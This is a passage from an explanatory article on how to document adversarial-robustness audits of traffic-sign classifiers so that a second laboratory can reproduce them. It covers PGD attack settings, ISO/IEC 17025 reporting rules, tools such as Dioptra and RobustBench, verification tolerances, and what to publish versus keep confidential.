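| Budget | 0.3 | Norm and pixel scale |
| Search | Nothing | Step size, steps, start, restarts, queries, stopping rule |
| Target rule | Nothing | Whether the attack aimed at a particular label |
| Randomness and hardware | Nothing | Seed, batch size, precision, processor |
| Results | 552 correct, 2,028 wrong | Results per image, altered images |
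| Rationale | Why 90% is enough in heavy rain | Reason for 0.3 |
| Deviations | Nothing | Whether there were any |

A reader can infer a few of the missing entries. PGD needs gradients, so the attacker presumably knows the weights. Accuracy is the measure, so any wrong answer counts as an error.

The paper describes one ResNet-18 when explaining the set-up, but its summary mentions two networks trained on German signs. A network hash next to each score would show which network produced it. In the slides, the requirement for independent data is number 30 in one place and 14 in another, so a record should quote a requirement's full wording as well as its number.

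The team ran its tests with its own toolbox. According to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the toolbox has functions for training networks and for running audit experiments on them, and BSI lists its software documentation among the project's results. A laboratory that wants to repeat the test should start with that documentation, because the toolbox's default values could suggest the missing norm or step size. The team may have changed the defaults, however, so they would not be enough to confirm which values it used.

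The gaps are understandable in a ten-page conference paper meant to show how a general requirement becomes a test, but they would be serious in a real approval.

### The requirement written out in full

A complete version of "PGD with a budget of 0.3" could read as follows. The attack's name, the budget of 0.3, the total of 2,580 images and the 90% target come from the German audit. The entries in italics are illustrative.

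1. The classifier must withstand an attacker who *has its weights, knows its defences* and can change the pixel values of a stored crop. *Any wrong sign type* counts as a success for the attacker.
2. The auditor tests the network whose hash is in the record, in the software environment saved with it. The attack changes the crop after rescaling to *48 by 48 pixels* and before normalisation.
3. The test uses *60 images of each of the 43 sign types* from *the official GTSRB test set*, listed by file name. The classifier must get at least *98%* of them right without an attack.
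4. The attack is PGD with *cross-entropy loss* and an *L-infinity* budget of 0.3 on a *scale from 0 to 1*. It takes *100 steps of 0.01* from each of *10 random starts*, chosen uniformly within the budget.
5. After each step, the software *rounds every value to a whole brightness level, towards the original*. It saves the first rounded image that the classifier gets wrong, while the search itself continues from the unrounded values.
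6. The auditor then runs *Square*, with *the same budget and 5,000 queries*, on every image that PGD did not break. An image counts as correct only if *both attacks fail*.
7. The auditor repeats item 4 with *200 steps*. If accuracy under PGD falls by more than *1 percentage point*, the search was too short, and the auditor must lengthen it before giving a verdict.
8. The classifier passes if it gets at least *2,351* of the 2,580 images right, which puts the lower end of the usual 95% range above 90%.

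Writing the budget out this way makes it clear that it is large enough to erase the numerals on a shaded sign. An auditor who notices this before the test can change the budget to 8/255, with a step size of 1/255, and leave the other items unchanged.

Item 6 guards against masked gradients. A stricter version of item 8 would calculate the range from the number of physical signs, not the number of images, and set a higher minimum.

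### What existing practice supplies

ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, sets the basic structure of the record. NIST's *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) lists the core items of a report, including a title, the laboratory's name and address, a unique identification and the customer's name. Someone must review and authorise the report before the laboratory issues it. *7.8.3 Specific Requirements for Test Reports* adds test conditions, a statement of conformity and the measurement uncertainty where readers need them to interpret the results.

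Since 2017 the laboratory has also had to confirm the decision rule with the customer when it reviews the request, and include the rule in the report, according to the *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018) from NATA, the Australian accreditation body. This rule specifies how the uncertainty affects the verdict. For the German threshold, it would determine in advance whether 2,330 correct answers are a pass.

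Every report must also state that the results relate only to the items tested. Under European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting*, a laboratory cannot rely on the product's unique serial number instead, even with the customer's written agreement. For a classifier, the item tested is one set of weights with its preprocessing. If a software update changes the weights or the preprocessing, the updated classifier is a new item, and the old result does not automatically apply to it.

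The standard requires laboratories to keep technical records that let somebody repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. But it applies to laboratories testing anything from concrete to drinking water, so it does not mention norms or step sizes. Each laboratory has to add these fields to its own test method.

Dioptra, a free test platform from NIST, can fill in many of the digital fields automatically. According to NIST, it takes snapshots of the resources in an experiment and tracks the full history of experiments and their inputs. Users can define an experiment in a single text file, which a second laboratory could rerun. NIST's *Why Dioptra* uses adversarial attacks as its motivating example, and the package description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists third-party assessment during audits as an intended use.

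Dioptra cannot record why the auditor chose a budget or whether a sticker was placed 5 mm too far to the left. NIST's description also lists user authentication as available but access controls as "coming soon". A laboratory that holds confidential weights from several suppliers should check the status of these controls before using a shared installation.

Attack libraries supply the attacks and the names of their settings. Fernández Llorca and colleagues counted 41 attacks on finished models in ART, 17 in Foolbox, 10 in SecML and 6 in CleverHans. The auditor has to export every setting the program used, because a list of manually entered settings leaves out the defaults.

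Public benchmarks show that a good record can be short. RobustBench, which Francesco Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks image classifiers under AutoAttack with fixed norms and budgets, and offers many of the ranked networks for download. In the annual verification competition, each case consists of a network file and a file defining exactly which image changes the verifier must consider. An audit could adopt this two-file format for its digital tests. However, RobustBench has no ranking for traffic signs, and neither project covers printed stickers.

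### How a second laboratory checks the record

The second laboratory should begin with the steps least affected by chance. If the results differ, it can start looking for the cause at the first step it failed to reproduce.

| Step | Expected result | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the hashes of weights and images | Identical | Wrong file or version |
| Classify the original images | Same labels, apart from near-ties | Preprocessing |
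| Measure the change to each altered image | None over budget | Norm, pixel scale or rounding |
| Classify the saved altered images | Same labels, apart from near-ties | Hardware or number precision |
| Rerun the attack with new random starts | Score within the agreed tolerance | Attack software or settings |
| Run a different attack | Score may fall | Weak original search |

The first four steps need no attack software and take minutes. A near-tie is an image whose margin is below a threshold both laboratories agree on beforehand, such as 0.001. The record lists the margins, so nobody can wrongly call an image a near-tie afterwards.

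The fifth step needs a numerical tolerance. The 1.6-point margin of error for a score of 21% on 2,580 images would be too wide, because it describes how much the score would vary with a new sample of images. Both laboratories use the same images, so only the random starts should change the score.

If 100 of the images each have an even chance of being classified correctly in a run, the number of correct classifications has a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7, so in 95% of cases two runs will differ by at most about 14 images, which gives a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points. The first laboratory can estimate the spread by running its attack several times with different seeds.

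Two laboratories can report the same total but disagree about individual images. If both find 552 correct answers, but only 500 of them are on the same images, they disagree about 104 images. In the example with 100 uncertain images, the random starts alone should cause disagreement about only 50, give or take 10, so something else must differ. The laboratories should therefore agree on a limit for image-by-image disagreement as well as for the total.

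The last step differs because a lower score does not mean that the first laboratory made a mistake. If either laboratory breaks an image within the budget, the attack works, and the auditor should count that image as an error in the final score. A supplier could object that enough repetitions would eventually fail any classifier. Fixing the number of runs and the second attack's query limit in advance, as item 6 of the requirement does for Square, addresses this objection.

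Physical tests need much wider tolerances. Suppose a sticker fools a car on eight of ten drives at one laboratory and five of ten at another. If the true rates were equal and the drives independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. For ten against five, the figure is only about 3%. The second laboratory should first test the original sticker and then print its own from the artwork file. If only the new print fails, the cause is probably the printing and not the site or the camera.

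Laboratories can also catch problems between audits. EDQM's *Evaluation & Reporting of Results*, guidance from the European body for the quality of medicines, explains that ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to monitor the validity of their results and record the data so that trends are visible. For attack tests, a laboratory could attack the same reference classifier every month with the same settings. If the classifier's accuracy under attack rises from 40% to 55% after a library update, the attack has become weaker.

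### What to publish

A complete record of a successful sticker attack is also a set of instructions for repeating it on the road. Withholding the whole record would protect drivers from copycats, but it would stop outsiders from finding mistakes in the test and other carmakers from checking their own systems.

Most fields are of little use to an attacker, because PGD, its usual settings and the libraries are already public. A few items are dangerous, such as artwork that works on a production car. One answer is to keep these in a separate part of the record.

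| Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|
| Requirement, threshold and rationale | Weights and details of defences |
| Threat model | Artwork and exact placement |
| Attack settings and software versions | Altered images and results per image |
| Overall scores, with and without the attack | Sign types on which the product is weakest |
| Hashes of the files in the annex | The files themselves |

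Because the hashes are published, nobody can later replace a file in the annex without being noticed. The supplier, the approval authority and a second laboratory bound by a confidentiality agreement can read both parts. Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for the weights, in which a trustworthy, independent third party gets confidential access for a white-box test.

UN Regulation 155 already divides approval documents in a similar way. According to the text reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, the approval authority uses a formal package as its basic reference and must ensure that this package remains available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The manufacturer may retain additional material but must open it to inspection.

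ISO/IEC 17025 also sets confidentiality rules and requires a laboratory to tell its customer in advance what it intends to publish. The contract should therefore list the public fields before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, a supplier with a poor score could try to move the embarrassing parts into the annex.

The public part of the record should include everything that determines how hard the test was. If readers know that an attack took ten steps from a single start, with no black-box check, they can give less weight to a score of 95% without seeing any of the images. If the auditor adds a second attack that the supplier should not be able to train for, its settings can stay secret until after the test.

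The auditor could publish the artwork once the supplier has fixed the weakness and a chosen share of the affected cars have the new software. Releasing it on a set date is risky, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and some never receive the update.

Most of this secrecy is unnecessary for research networks. The German team trained its ResNet-18 on public images, so publishing its weights and the altered images would not have exposed any carmaker's product. A testing laboratory could publish a full record for such a network to demonstrate its method, then apply the same method confidentially to commercial classifiers.
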